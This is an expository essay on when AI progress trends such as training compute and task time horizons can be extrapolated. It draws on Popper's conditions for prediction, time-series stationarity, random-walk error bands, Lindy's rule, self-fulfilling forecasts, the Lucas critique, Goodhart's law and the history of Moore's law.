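# Which AI trends can be extrapolated, and which cannot

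## Popper's three conditions and the AI trends they are applied to

Extrapolation is forecasting a quantity by assuming that the pattern in its past values will continue. Researchers often use it for artificial intelligence (AI) because several measures of the field have risen along smooth curves for years: the computation used to build a system, the scores systems get on tests, and the length of the tasks they can finish. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of how people forecast AI, finds that similar methods have done reasonably well in neighbouring fields. Their main limitation, according to the review, is that they assume continuity and so cannot foresee a breakthrough or a plateau.

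In 1948, the Austrian-born philosopher of science Karl Popper (1902–1994) argued that long-range prediction works only for systems that are isolated, stationary and recurrent. He was attacking Marxism, but his conditions also work well as a test of when it is reasonable to extend the line on a chart of AI progress, once it is clear what the chart shows.

### What the charts measure

The AI systems behind today's chatbots are neural networks, which are mathematical functions with billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. The parameters start out random, so the network's first output is noise. In training, software gives the network a stretch of text, compares its prediction of the next word or word fragment with the actual one, and adjusts every parameter slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this over trillions of fragments. In later stages, the software rewards answers that human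 raters prefer or that pass an automatic check.

The usual measure of how much computation went into a model is its training compute, the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP) used to train it. One FLOP is roughly one addition or multiplication of two decimal numbers. Erdil (2025), in *What AI can currently do is not the story*, written for the research institute Epoch AI, estimates that the human brain performs about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. A person has lived for roughly a billion seconds by the age of thirty, which makes 10²⁴ FLOP for a lifetime's learning. The leading AI models passed that figure in training around 2023.

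Researchers test what a trained model can do by running it on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a fixed scoring method. Most are scored as a percentage, so the score cannot exceed 100.

Compute has no such ceiling, and it tends to grow by a proportion each year and not by a fixed amount. The natural description of that kind of growth is a doubling time. If a quantity starts at x₀ and doubles every T months, its value after t months is

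x(t) = x₀ · 2^(t/T)

The best-known example in AI is the time horizon, which is the length of task that a model completes with a stated probability, measured by how long a human expert needs. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), a paper from the evaluation organisation METR, reports that the time horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. That is growth by a factor of 2^(12/7), or about 3.3, per year.

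On an ordinary chart such a series hugs the floor for years and then shoots off the page, which is why forecasters plot it on a logarithmic axis. There, equal distances stand for equal multiplications: the step from 1 to 10 is as tall as the step from 10 to 100. Taking logarithms of the formula gives

log x(t) = log x₀ + (log 2 / T) · t

and this is the equation of a straight line in t. A straight line on a logarithmic chart therefore means constant percentage growth. A steeper line means a shorter doubling time, and a bend means that the growth rate has changed.

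A straight trend line does not show that growth will continue, because growth that will eventually level off at a ceiling follows an S-shaped (logistic) curve, and the early part of that curve looks almost exactly like an exponential. The METR researchers had twelve leading models to fit, found no levelling off, and judged it "essentially impossible to predict when or if it will plateau". Physics does set a ceiling for hardware, but it may be far off. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) discusses the limits on Moore's law, the long-running doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years, and cites one estimate that leaves room for some 600 years of further doubling. Knowing that a ceiling exists is little help without knowing roughly where it is. The reason for extending a trend line has to come from knowledge of what produces the trend, which is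 the kind of knowledge that Popper's argument is about.

### The argument of 1948

Popper gave his address, "Prediction and Prophecy in the Social Sciences", to a philosophy congress in Amsterdam and later reprinted it in *Conjectures and Refutations* (1963). In it he criticised historicism, his name for the doctrine that social scientists should predict the course of history much as astronomers predict eclipses. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* also lays out his argument, which has four steps.

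1. Predictions in science are normally conditional. They have the form "if A happens, B will happen". If the water in a kettle gets hot enough, it boils. If a government controls prices during a shortage and has no effective way to punish offenders, a black market develops.
2. An unconditional prediction, a plain "B will happen", needs one thing more: the knowledge that A in fact holds. A doctor who has diagnosed scarlet fever can say outright that the patient will get a rash.
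3. Long-range predictions of the unconditional kind follow from conditional ones only where the system is "well isolated, stationary, and recurrent".
4. Such systems are rare in nature, and modern society is not one of them. Nobody, therefore, can derive long-range prophecies about society from science.

The argument depends mainly on the third step, which Popper supported more by example than by proof. His reasoning must be roughly that a forecast for a distant date needs A to hold until then, and only a system of this special sort gives any assurance of that. His example is eclipses. Astronomers can name the day of an eclipse far ahead because immense stretches of empty space keep other bodies from disturbing the solar system, and the planets repeat their orbits, so the arrangement stays the same from one century to the next. This is a lucky feature of the solar system, not of physics in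 general. The philosopher Daniel Little makes the point in *Revisiting Popper* with a planetary system that is still forming. Physicists know the forces at work there, but so much debris is in orbit that they cannot predict the system's course even roughly.

Popper did not formally define "stationary", "isolated" and "recurrent", so a forecaster needs working definitions. A series of numbers can be called stationary if the rule that generates it (its average change and the spread around it) stays the same over time, even if the level rises. It is then isolated if nothing outside the system, and no reaction to the forecast itself, changes that rule. It is recurrent if the same kind of case happens often enough for people to check a regularity against many instances. This sense of "stationary" is broader than the everyday one, but it fits the solar system, where the planets move according to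 a fixed rule.

In AI, "If developers use ten times the compute and keep the method the same, the model's error will fall by so much" is a conditional prediction, like the one about the kettle. "Models will be this good by 2030" is unconditional, but it depends on several As: investors keep paying, factories keep delivering chips, researchers keep finding improvements, and governments do not step in. Someone who extends the line on a chart assumes all of them, usually without listing them.

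Popper thought it was a mistake to confuse trends with laws. Laws are universal, but a trend, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains his view, is a singular historical fact, and it may stop or reverse when the conditions that produced it change. Jordan (1963), in *Philosophy and Ideology*, similarly distinguished predictions, which scientists deduce from laws and known starting conditions, from forecasts, which continue a trend assuming other things stay the same. Jordan says forecasts fail because forecasters do not know all the conditions on which the trend depends. A demographer can safely ignore the unknown conditions for a few years, but not for long.

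*The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026) recounts that in 1960 von Foerster, Mora and Amiot fitted a hyperbola to two thousand years of world population data. In their curve, population is proportional to 1/(t* − t), so the growth rate rises as the population grows and the total becomes infinite at the date t*, which they put at Friday, 13 November 2026. The curve fit the past data well, but by October 2026, a month before that date, the extrapolation had failed because larger populations had stopped growing faster than smaller ones.

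### Knowledge that does not exist yet

Nine years after the address, in the preface to *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), Popper wrote that his earlier arguments had shown historicism to be a poor method without refuting it, and that he could now refute it on logical grounds alone. He argued that the growth of knowledge strongly influences human history, and that nobody can predict by scientific methods how scientific knowledge will grow. He concluded that nobody can predict the course of history, and that a theoretical science of history modelled on theoretical physics is impossible.

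The argument depends on the second statement, and the preface gives the reason for it: "we cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow". The blogger naimisha_forest, in *Can we predict the future course of history?*, illustrates this by arguing that anyone in 1957 who had a clear idea of the internet and how it would work would have made it part of the knowledge of 1957. Popper published a fuller proof in *The Open Universe* (1982), meant to show that no scientific predictor, whether a person or a calculating machine, can predict its own future results. He credited the proof's technique to a personal communication from the mathematician Alan Turing around 1950.

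This second argument applies more strongly to AI than to most industries. The performance developers get from a given stock of chips and text depends on their methods, and every improvement in method is new knowledge. The later part of any long extrapolation of AI performance therefore includes the effect of discoveries that nobody has made yet. Some discoveries also change what there is to measure. Erdil reproduces a 2016 table in which the AI researcher Andrew Ng listed what the systems of the day could and could not do. The table omits question answering, reading comprehension, image generation, programming and mathematics, which had no trend lines to extend.

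*Why I no longer find rationalist AI safety arguments*, a forum post, applies Popper's argument to *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI overtakes people within a few years. It concludes that the whole exercise rests on something Popper proved impossible, since "unknown explanations cannot be predicted from known ones". Popper claimed less than this, because the same preface allows for predictions that certain developments will take place under certain conditions, in economics for example, and limits the refutation to the part of history that new knowledge influences. New knowledge influences a large part of AI's development, but this does not settle how much the argument rules out.

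### How far the objections reach

Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History* accepts Popper's logic but argues that it proves little. "Future knowledge" here means, by definition, what people do not yet know, so of course nobody knows it now. We can't infer from this whether there will be any such knowledge, or what else a forecaster can foresee. The article compares Popper to a professor who announces that his students will miss some exam questions because nobody can know the answers to questions they don't know the answers to.

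A more useful objection for extrapolating trends is that the pace of discovery can be predictable even when its content is not. Turchin, in *Human unpredictability is overrated*, argues that discoveries depend on a receptive scientific community as well as on individual brilliance. Other scientists ignored Gregor Mendel's work on heredity in 1865, and then three geneticists rediscovered it in 1900 and published within two months of each other. He also cites Moore's law, which ran for decades. Moore's law is a strong objection to Popper's second argument, because people could extend the trend in 1975 without knowing how later engineers would make transistors smaller.

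The pace of progress should be steadier than its content, because a total over many cases is more predictable than any single case. In another of Turchin's examples, nobody can say which individuals will take their own lives, but the yearly number for the whole United States is predictable within a small margin. Similarly, if progress comes from many small improvements, their total may well rise smoothly, while a field that depends on one big idea gets no such averaging. A smooth pace is still a trend, though, so the first argument applies to it too.

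An exchange about longtermism, the view that the far future should weigh heavily in present decisions, addressed whether that first argument draws a sharp boundary. Max Daniel, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, had objected that forecasting climate and forecasting AI differ "in degree, not in kind", because both are uncertain and both use laws as well as trends. In *Why longtermism isn't an idea that could save one hundred billion trillion lives*, vmasrani replied that AI forecasts rest on trends, which stop, while climate forecasts rest on physical laws, such as those behind the greenhouse effect, which hold everywhere and always.

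The reply is right about the physics, but a projection of the climate in 2100 also requires an estimate of how much carbon dioxide people will emit, which no physical law supplies. Most real forecasts similarly combine known laws with estimates that no law supplies. Popper himself recognized degrees of predictability. He counted the life cycles of organisms as "semi-stationary" and therefore predictable, so long as one ignores the slow changes of evolution, and he allowed that a student of history might foresee some developments to the limited extent that history repeats itself. It seems sensible to use the three conditions as a scale, on which the better a system meets them, the further ahead one can reasonably extrapolate its trends.

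Numerical trends also have an advantage over the historicists' prophecies because they can turn out wrong on a known date. Marxists could always explain away a revolution that failed to arrive, but a forecast that a quantity will reach a certain value by a certain month leaves much less room for that. In *Popper vs macrohistory*, a talk to the Oxford Karl Popper Society, Sandberg (2021) asked how to study long-range futures in a falsifiable way and argued that Popper's critique goes too far in places. As Jordan noted, though, a forecast that comes true shows only that the trend persisted, and doesn't confirm any theory of why.

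Short-range forecasts depend much less on Popper's conditions than long-range ones do. In his essay *Predictions*, Little ranks kinds of social prediction by how defensible they are. He considers projecting a stable trend into the near future the most defensible, though he adds that stable trends sometimes break. Single events are much harder to predict (the collapse of the Soviet Union surprised the experts), and he considers forecasting the total state of a society from laws of change entirely indefensible. In 2009 he was willing to predict that unemployment in Michigan would exceed 10% within six months, but not whether China would become more democratic within twenty years.

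A small error in the estimated growth rate of an exponential trend compounds over time. Suppose a forecaster estimates a doubling time of seven months when the true figure is nine. After one year, the forecast multiplies the starting value by 3.3 when the true factor is 2.5, so it is about 30% too high. After five years, the forecast factor is roughly 380 and the true one about 100. This error arises even if the trend continues unchanged, and the new abilities that worry Erdil would add to it. He trusts extrapolation to give the rate of progress on tasks that AI can already do at some minimal level. For tasks that it cannot yet do, or does very badly, he would start instead from how hard the task is and what resources the human brain needs for it. He advises against relying even on the present rate of change for forecasts more than a few years ahead.

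## Stationarity: what must stay constant for a trend to continue

Statisticians have an exact version of the condition that the rule behind a series stays constant. They call a series z₁, z₂, z₃ and so on weakly stationary if its average and its variance (the average squared distance from the average) are the same at every date, and if the covariance of two values, which measures how far they move together, depends only on the gap between their dates. In symbols, for every date t and gap k,

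E[z_t] = μ, Var(z_t) = s², Cov(z_t, z_{t+k}) = γ(k)

Under these conditions, past years are a fair sample of future years. Growing quantities do not meet them directly, because their average rises. *Stationarity and differencing*, a teaching page from Duke University, explains that most statistical forecasting methods assume a series can be made approximately stationary by transforming it. For exponential growth, the forecaster takes the logarithm of each year's value, y_t, and subtracts the previous year's logarithm to get the yearly growth, z_t = y_t − y_{t−1}. If this new series is stationary, its past average is a sensible forecast of its future average, however much the original series has grown.

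### Levels, growth rates and relations

A "stable" trend can mean a constant level, a constant growth rate or a constant relation between two growing quantities, and each supports a different forecast.

The price of coal comes close to having a constant level. *How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) reports that it fluctuated by a factor of about three over 150 years, after adjusting for inflation, with no long-term trend. The price of solar modules has come closer to a constant rate of decline. In 2013 dollars, a watt of solar capacity cost about $1,910 in 1956 and $0.82 in 2013, and since 1980 the price has fallen by about 10% a year.

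Theodore Wright described a constant relation in 1936, using the cost of aircraft. In Wright's law, the unit cost y depends on x, the number of units that manufacturers have ever made:

y = B · x^(−w)

Each doubling of x multiplies the cost by 2^(−w). With w = 0.32, a doubling cuts the cost by 20%, whether it takes one year or ten. This is a conditional prediction in Popper's sense, so predicting when the cost will fall to a given level also requires a forecast of production.

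A constant relation and a constant growth rate are easy to confuse because they often occur together. D. Sahal pointed out in 1979 that if cost falls as e^(−mt) while cumulative production grows as e^(gt), then cost also follows Wright's law with exponent w = m/g. During such a period, it is impossible to tell from the data whether time or production is the better predictor of cost.

Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, tested the two ideas against each other on 62 technologies with 10 to 39 years of records. They generalised Moore's law to mean that a technology's unit cost falls exponentially with time, and they added four other formulas from the literature. They tested the formulas by hindcasting, which meant fitting each one to the data up to some past year, forecasting the later years and comparing the forecasts with what happened.

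Wright's law gave the best forecasts, with Moore's law close behind. The error curve that Nagy and colleagues fitted to 37,745 hindcasts implies that a typical forecast was wrong by a factor of roughly 1.5 after ten years and 3 after twenty. They dropped a formula combining time and production because it fitted the past well but forecast badly, evidently having fitted the noise as well as the pattern. Wright's and Moore's laws did about equally well because production had grown roughly exponentially in almost every case. A follow-up, *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), again found Wright's law only slightly ahead, and when one law forecast too much progress, the other usually did too, by a similar amount.

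Wright's law and Moore's law would make different predictions if the growth rate of production changed. Nagy and colleagues give the example of solar modules, whose production was doubling about every three years. If it began to double faster, Wright's law would predict that costs would fall faster, while Moore's law would predict that they would keep falling at the same rate. The paper's database had too few cases of this kind to decide between the laws.

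A scaling law is a fitted formula that links a model's error to its compute, size and data, and that relation stays constant. The trend in AI performance over time also depends on how fast developers increase compute. If that growth slowed, the performance trend would slow too, even if the scaling law still held exactly.

### A fixed trend line and a random walk with drift

Even with a constant average growth rate, a forecaster has to decide what happens after an unusual year. Suppose that a late delivery of chips leaves some quantity 20% below its trend. One model treats the trend as a fixed line, to which the series returns:

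y_t = y₀ + μt + e_t

Here μ is the average yearly growth and e_t is that year's shock, a random disturbance with an average of zero. The shock affects one year only, so the lost 20% comes back. The alternative is a random walk with drift:

y_t = y_{t−1} + μ + e_t

In this model, each year's growth starts from where the previous year ended, so a shock never fades. After t years the series equals y₀ + μt plus the sum of all the shocks so far, while the fixed-line model includes only the latest shock.

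The difference is easy to miss on a chart. *The Stark Difference Between the Prediction Intervals*, a teaching note from Southern Methodist University, plots 100 simulated points from each model, with the same slope and shock size. Both sets climb steadily, but the fixed-line points keep crossing their line, while the random walk drifts to one side of its line and stays there for long stretches.

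The two models' forecasts differ far more than their charts. If the forecaster knows μ exactly and the shocks have variance s², the error variance around a fixed line is s² at any horizon. For a random walk it is hs² after h years, because the variances of independent shocks add up, so the typical error grows with the square root of the horizon. The teaching note *Notes on the random walk model* (Nau, 2014) gives the example of a forecast four steps ahead, whose error band is twice as wide as that of a forecast one step ahead. Nau adds that most economists prefer models of the random-walk type, because in their experience outcomes fall outside the narrow bands of a fixed line much more often than the bands imply.

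In practice nobody knows μ exactly. A forecaster estimates it from n past yearly changes, and the average of n independent changes has variance s²/n. An error in the yearly rate counts h times over h years, which multiplies its variance by h². Adding this to the accumulated shocks gives

variance of the forecast error = s²(h + h²/n)

Suppose a quantity has grown by 0.7 orders of magnitude (OOM, factors of ten) a year, or fivefold, for n = 6 years, with yearly shocks of s = 0.2 OOM. The variance of a forecast one year ahead is 0.04 × (1 + 1/6) = 0.047, and its square root, the forecast error, is about 0.22 OOM. Four years ahead, the variance is 0.04 × (4 + 16/6) = 0.27, and the error is about 0.52 OOM, a factor of 3.3.

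| Years ahead | Central forecast of growth | Typical error in OOM | Typical error as a factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 times | 0.22 | 1.6 |
| 2 | 25 times | 0.33 | 2.1 |
| 4 | 630 times | 0.52 | 3.3 |
| 6 | 16,000 times | 0.69 | 4.9 |
| 10 | 10 million times | 1.03 | 11 |

If the trend were a fixed line of known slope with the same shocks, the typical error would be 0.2 OOM, a factor of 1.6, in every row. For the random walk, the two terms in the formula are equal when h = n. When a forecaster with six years of data looks more than six years ahead, a misjudged growth rate therefore adds more to the typical error than future shocks do.

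The estimated growth rate can also depend heavily on where the record starts. The average yearly change equals the last value minus the first, divided by the number of years, because the values in between cancel out. In Nau's example, the S&P 500 share index grew by an average of about 0.57% a month from 1950 to 2009, but the estimate would have been high using only the 1950s and close to zero using only the 1970s.

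### How the formula did on past technologies

Farmer and Lafond tested whether actual forecast errors are as large as the formula implies. They collected cost records for 66 technologies, including chemicals, computer hardware, energy, household goods, food and DNA sequencing. They kept the 53 whose costs had fallen by a statistically significant amount, which excluded crude oil and nuclear electricity, among others. For each year in the records, they estimated the average change and the spread from only the previous five changes, then forecast costs up to 20 years ahead. This gave 6,391 forecasts. They divided each error by that technology's estimated spread so that they could pool the results.

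The squared errors grew with the horizon roughly in proportion to h + h²/n, but they were about twice as large as the formula predicted, even after a correction for having estimated the spread as well as the growth rate. Farmer and Lafond attribute this to autocorrelation, meaning that a year of unusually fast progress tends to be followed by another. They added a parameter that carries 63% of each year's shock into the next year's growth, and the predicted errors then matched the real ones at almost every horizon. In the worked example above, doubling the squared error raises the four-year figure from 0.52 to 0.73 OOM, which is a factor of about five.

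The 63% is a weak spot because they chose it to make the errors match. When they measured the carry-over directly in the individual series, it averaged about 25%, which their statistical test of the errors rejects. They say the series are too short to show whether the model is correctly specified.

Farmer and Lafond found that forecast errors kept shrinking as they lengthened the record from 4 yearly changes to 16, roughly as expected for a stationary process. If growth rates had changed often, the older data would have been misleading, and forecasts based on only the last few years would have done better. So growth rates in the technologies they studied were steady enough for a longer history to help.

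It is less clear how far this carries over to AI. Farmer and Lafond selected the 53 technologies using their complete records, but a forecaster at the time could not have known which ones would keep improving. They also studied unit cost rather than production, and their exploratory work suggested that production is more likely than cost to depart from exponential growth. Training compute is a total that depends on what developers spend, so it resembles production more than cost.

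Technologies that improved faster also had larger shocks. DNA sequencing, the fastest in the data, improved by about 0.36 OOM a year, roughly half the rate in the worked example. Extending Farmer and Lafond's fitted line to the example's 0.7 OOM a year gives yearly shocks of about 0.5 OOM instead of 0.2, and a four-year error of about a factor of 25. This goes well beyond their data, but it suggests that the illustrative value of 0.2 is low.

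### Structural breaks

A structural break is a date at which the rule behind a series changes, for example when its growth rate jumps. The formula has no term for breaks because its derivation assumes that μ and s are constant. Its error bars therefore show how far a forecast is likely to miss if the rule stays the same. They don't account for the chance that the rule changes.

A break causes a larger forecast error than a shock of the same size. If the quantity in the worked example grows by 0.35 OOM in one year instead of 0.7 and then returns to its usual rate, it stays 0.35 OOM below the forecast. If its growth rate falls permanently to 0.35 OOM per year, the gap widens by that amount every year and reaches 1.4 OOM, a factor of 25, after four years. The formula would put the chance of a shortfall that large well below 1%.

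In the first year, a break in the trend looks the same as an ordinary slow year. Growth of 0.35 OOM is 1.75 shock sizes below the average, and in a series with no break about one year in 25 is at least that slow. The forecaster has to wait for more data, and the error grows in the meantime. Once the break is clear, the old years no longer help estimate the new rate, so n, the number of usable years, starts again from a small number. With two years of new data instead of six, the error of a four-year forecast rises from a factor of 3.3 to 4.9.

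The spread can change as well as the average. Nau estimated the daily movement of the dollar–euro exchange rate from ten years of data and got a 95% range of 1.350 to 1.486 for four weeks ahead. When he used only the data since January 2008, a more turbulent period, the range widened to 1.306 to 1.530.

Farmer and Lafond acknowledge several clear breaks in their records. They did not model the breaks, but their hindcasts spanned them, so the measured errors include their effect. They conclude that breaks are neither large enough nor common enough to make forecasting useless. That finding applies to 53 technologies taken together, so it offers limited reassurance to someone relying on a forecast for just one.

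In *Not Sigmoids, Not Exponentials*, Runchey objects that people who forecast AI trends do not specify in advance which observations would make them give up on the trend. He says that METR's work on time horizons commits to an exponential and a doubling time, so forecasters can always respond to a surprising result by revising the doubling time instead of rejecting the model. He prefers a model that the physicist Didier Sornette developed for financial bubbles, in which growth speeds up towards a critical date, with oscillations that become more frequent. If the date passes without a change of regime, the model has failed. Runchey did not fit it to AI data because METR's series is too short to determine the model's seven parameters.

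His complaint is fair for forecasts that are a single line. A random walk with stated error bars is better, because the forecaster can say in advance that a result outside the 95% range will count against a constant growth rate. But this only helps detect a break after it happens. Runchey also takes from Sornette the idea that the largest events in a system often come from a mechanism that was not active before. If so, no curve fitted to the earlier data could have predicted them.

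### Lindy's rule

The error formula does not give the chance of a break, so that chance has to be estimated another way. In May 2026, Scott Alexander proposed a default in *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten replying to people who expect AI's growth to flatten into an S-shaped curve. He agrees that the best method is to understand the process, as epidemiologists do when they work out how many people a disease can still infect. When nobody understands the process, he uses Lindy's rule, which predicts that it will last about as long again as it already has.

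In the version Alexander uses, the chance that something which has lasted t years will end within the next u years is

u / (t + u)

When u equals t, the chance is one half. Alexander dates the current era of AI from 2019, so t = 7, and the chance that the trend ends within the next two years is 2/9, or 22%.

The answer "seven more years" is a median, not an average, although Alexander's essay uses both words. At age t, the chance of surviving at least u more years is t/(t + u), which shrinks so slowly as u grows that the average remaining life is infinite. *Technosignatures longevity and Lindy's law* (2024), a paper on how long signals from other civilisations might last, shows that if the average remaining life equals the present age instead, lifetimes must follow a distribution with a thinner tail. The chance of surviving u more years is then (t/(t + u))², the square of the previous figure.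 For AI since 2019, this raises the chance of an end within two years from 22% to 40% and lowers the median remaining life from seven years to about three.

There is a reasonable argument for the rule when the observer does not know how likely a process is to end. *The Lindy Effect* (Ord, 2023) shows that the effect can appear even if the process does not become sturdier with age. The chance of ending each year can be constant, as long as the observer does not know it, because long survival is evidence that the chance is low. In the simplest case, every constant ending rate from zero upwards is equally plausible at the start, and a process that has survived t years has a t/(t + u) chance of lasting another u years, which is exactly Alexander's formula. Ord also notes that researchers have confirmed the effect for some categories of things and not for others.

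The physicist Carlton Caves is more critical of this formula, which is also known as Gott's rule. J. Richard Gott justified it by assuming that an observer does not arrive at a special moment in a thing's life. Caves (2008), in *Predicting future duration from present age*, argues that this assumption supports the formula only while the observer does not know the thing's age. Once the age is known, the forecast depends entirely on prior beliefs about how long such things last. Caves's example is the Chicago White Sox, who won the World Series in 2005 for the first time since 1917. In 1996, Gott's rule put their chance of winning by 2005 at 10%, while giving every club an equal chance each year would have made it 26%.

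The choice of starting date matters even more for AI. Alexander concedes that people date the scaling era from 2019 "sort of arbitrarily", and that AI had been improving dramatically since at least 2017. Starting from 2017 only slightly lowers the chance that the trend ends within two years, to 18%. But measured capability appears to have started growing faster around September 2024, when the first reasoning model (a model trained to work through long intermediate steps before answering) appeared. If we start from then, the chance was about 55% when Alexander wrote and 47% in December 2026.

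Either date is defensible, depending on the question. Counting from 2019 is reasonable when asking whether AI will keep improving quickly, at whatever rate. But extending a line with a particular slope assumes that the slope will persist, and the present slope dates only from 2024. Counting from 2024, the rule gives a 64% chance that the rate will change again within four years, so a four-year error bar from the random-walk formula describes the less likely case, in which the rate stays the same. The rule doesn't predict the direction of the change. A trend can end by speeding up, as the earlier one apparently did in 2024.

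Caves accepts Gott's rule only for things with no identifiable time scale. In an earlier paper with the same main title, *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age*, he shows that the rule implies a yearly ending rate of 1/T at age T, which falls as the thing gets older. A person's risk of death rises in later life, so the rule fails badly for people. Forecasters can estimate time scales for parts of AI progress, such as how long developers can keep building larger data centres. Alexander himself reports that forecasters who study this expect scaling to be possible at the current rate for only another few years. Where such an estimate is available, it should replace the rule.

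## Isolation and recurrence: outside influences and repeated cases

How long developers can keep building larger data centres depends on lenders, electricity suppliers and governments, none of which appear on a chart of AI progress. A series can be affected by outside events and still be isolated, as long as they don't change the rule behind it. The random-walk formula already allows for shocks such as a late delivery of chips. Isolation fails when the average growth or the spread around it changes.

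### Three ways to lose isolation

An outside shock, such as a war, a recession or an export ban, can change a trend. In *Moore's Law and the Economics of Semiconductor Price Trends*, Flamm (2004) reports that memory chip prices, adjusted for quality, fell by about 40% a year from 1975 to 1985, but by only 20% a year from 1985 to 1994. Flamm calls the second period exceptional because of trade disputes and government intervention, followed near the end by a burst of demand for personal computers.

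Another cause is that people may change what they do when they learn of a forecast or of a measure they will be judged by.

The remaining cause is feedback, where a system's output becomes part of its own input. Feedback of constant strength, as in compound interest, does not harm a forecast, but feedback that starts too small to notice and then grows does. Suppose a technology's growth rate is proportional to the research effort put into it. Human effort stays constant, while the technology itself does work equal to 1% of that effort today, and this contribution doubles every year. After three years the growth rate is only 7% higher than today, too small a change to distinguish from noise. After eight years it is 3.5 times as high. AI that helps with AI research could produce this pattern, and chips have long helped engineers design better chips.

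### Forecasts that change the outcome

Merton (1948), in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, imagines a sound bank that fails because depositors believe a false rumour that it is unsound and withdraw their savings. He points out that predicting the return of Halley's comet, by contrast, does not affect its orbit. He also describes the "suicidal prophecy", a prediction that leads people to act in ways that make it fail. Popper called a prediction's influence on events the "Oedipus effect", as *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies* (2009) notes.

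In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern had concluded that such reactions make accurate economic forecasting impossible, since any forecast with enough authority changes the economy it describes. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, recount the reply that Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, published in 1954. Let R(f) be the outcome that follows when a forecaster publishes the forecast f, with both on a scale from 0 to 1. The forecast is accurate if

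R(f) = f

If R is continuous, at least one such forecast exists. On a square chart with f along the bottom and R(f) up the side, any unbroken line from the left edge to the right edge must touch the diagonal, where R(f) = f.

*Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (2022) contains a formula for an election in which a confident forecast keeps the favourite's supporters at home. If p is the favourite's chance when nobody publishes a forecast, the chance after publication is

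R(f) = 0.5w + (1 − w)p, where w = 4(f − 0.5)²

Suppose an event has a 90% chance of happening if no forecast is published. Publishing a forecast of 90% lowers the chance to 64%, which makes the forecast 26 points too high. An accurate forecast would be 77.7%, because publishing that number lowers the chance to 77.7%.

The proof fails if the reaction is abrupt. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) gives a simplified Covid example, in which the government orders social distancing if the forecast chance of a large outbreak exceeds 50%, and distancing always prevents the outbreak. A forecast above 50% leads to distancing and no outbreak, while a lower one leads to an outbreak, so every forecast is wrong. The solution is to publish two conditional forecasts, one of many cases without distancing and one of few cases with it.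 Both hold whatever the government decides, as Popper's conditional predictions do.

A self-fulfilling forecast also makes the forecaster look better than they are. If someone announces a 90% chance of an event whose chance was 30%, and the announcement raises that chance to 60%, the error falls from 60 percentage points to 30. A good track record is therefore weaker evidence of skill when the people who produce the outcome also read the forecasts.

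### The Lucas critique and Goodhart's law

The economist Robert Lucas (1976), in *Econometric Policy Evaluation*, applied the problem of reactions to government policy. Economists of the time described the economy with equations of the form

y_{t+1} = F(y_t, x_t, θ, e_t)

where y is the state of the economy, x is policy, e is a random shock and θ is a set of fixed numbers that they estimated from past data. They then put a new policy into x and read off the result. Lucas objected that θ summarises the decisions of people and firms. Their best decisions depend on what they expect, and what they expect depends on the rule that the government follows. In place of θ he wrote θ(λ), where λ stands for that rule. Data gathered under one rule give θ for that rule only.

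Lucas applied this to a tax credit for firms that buy equipment. The standard estimates assumed that firms expected any tax change to be permanent, but a firm that expects a credit to disappear next year has an extra reason to buy machines now. For a credit that is typically off for five years and then on for one, he calculated that switching it on raises investment by about 4.5 times the standard estimate. He acknowledged that the ratio would be somewhat smaller if firms adjusted more slowly than in his model.

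The relation between inflation and output has the same weakness. In Lucas's model, sellers produce more when prices rise faster than they expected, so higher inflation reliably accompanies higher output as long as average inflation stays the same. If the government permanently raises inflation to exploit this link, sellers come to expect the new rate and the extra output disappears.

Goodhart's law came from a similar failure in the 1970s. Central banks had begun to set targets for the money supply, each using the measure of money with the steadiest relation to national income. In 1974 the Bank of England published Hacche's *The demand for money in the United Kingdom*, which re-examined equations that an earlier paper had judged accurate enough to guide policy. By 1975 such relations had broken down in many countries. Charles Goodhart (2018), in *Goodhart's law*, recalls telling a conference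 that year that a pattern in past data "will tend to collapse" when officials start to use it for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later gave the law its popular form, that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

The oil shock of 1973–74 could explain part of the breakdown, but it hit every measure of money, and Goodhart observed that the relations failed worst for the measures central banks had chosen as targets. That comparison is the best evidence for his law, although he describes the law as a humorous remark based on limited observation. He considers it somewhat broader than Lucas's critique, because officials who set a target also have a reason to show they met it. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* treats AI benchmarks as a case of Goodhart's law, since developers can train for a test and raise the score without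 a matching gain in general ability.

### Moore's law as an industry plan

Moore's law is a useful test of both isolation and recurrence because the chip industry knew about it and eventually planned around it. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, forecast that the number of components on a chip would double every year for ten years. In 1975 he slowed the forecast to a doubling every two years. *Establishing Moore's Law* (Mollick, 2006) quotes his recollection that nobody was planning their business around the 1975 version. Planning around the law therefore probably explains little of its early accuracy.

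That changed as the law became famous. Flamm describes the industry through the 1980s as a "self-reinforcing expectations mechanism". Each firm expected its rivals to bring out a new generation of memory chips every three years, so it did the same to stay competitive. Moore came to think that the law "almost drove the semiconductor industry", according to van Gerven's *Gordon Moore (1929-2023) saw the future*.

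In 1992 US chipmakers and their suppliers published a joint roadmap of the technologies that future generations of chips would need and the dates by which they had to be ready. The 1994 edition kept the three-year interval between generations. Manufacturers then introduced the next generation a year early, and the 1997 edition adopted a two-year interval for the one after it. The 1999 edition called for a return to a slower pace, but manufacturers ignored it and introduced another generation after two years.

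Lucas's argument fits the first part of this history. The three-year interval was steady while firms expected one another to keep to it, and it ended when their expectations changed. But American firms were responding to pressure from Korean and Taiwanese firms as well as to the roadmap, and Flamm thinks it may be impossible to tell how much the coordination contributed. The industry disregarded the roadmap's 1999 edition, which suggests that a shared plan has less influence when competition pushes against it.

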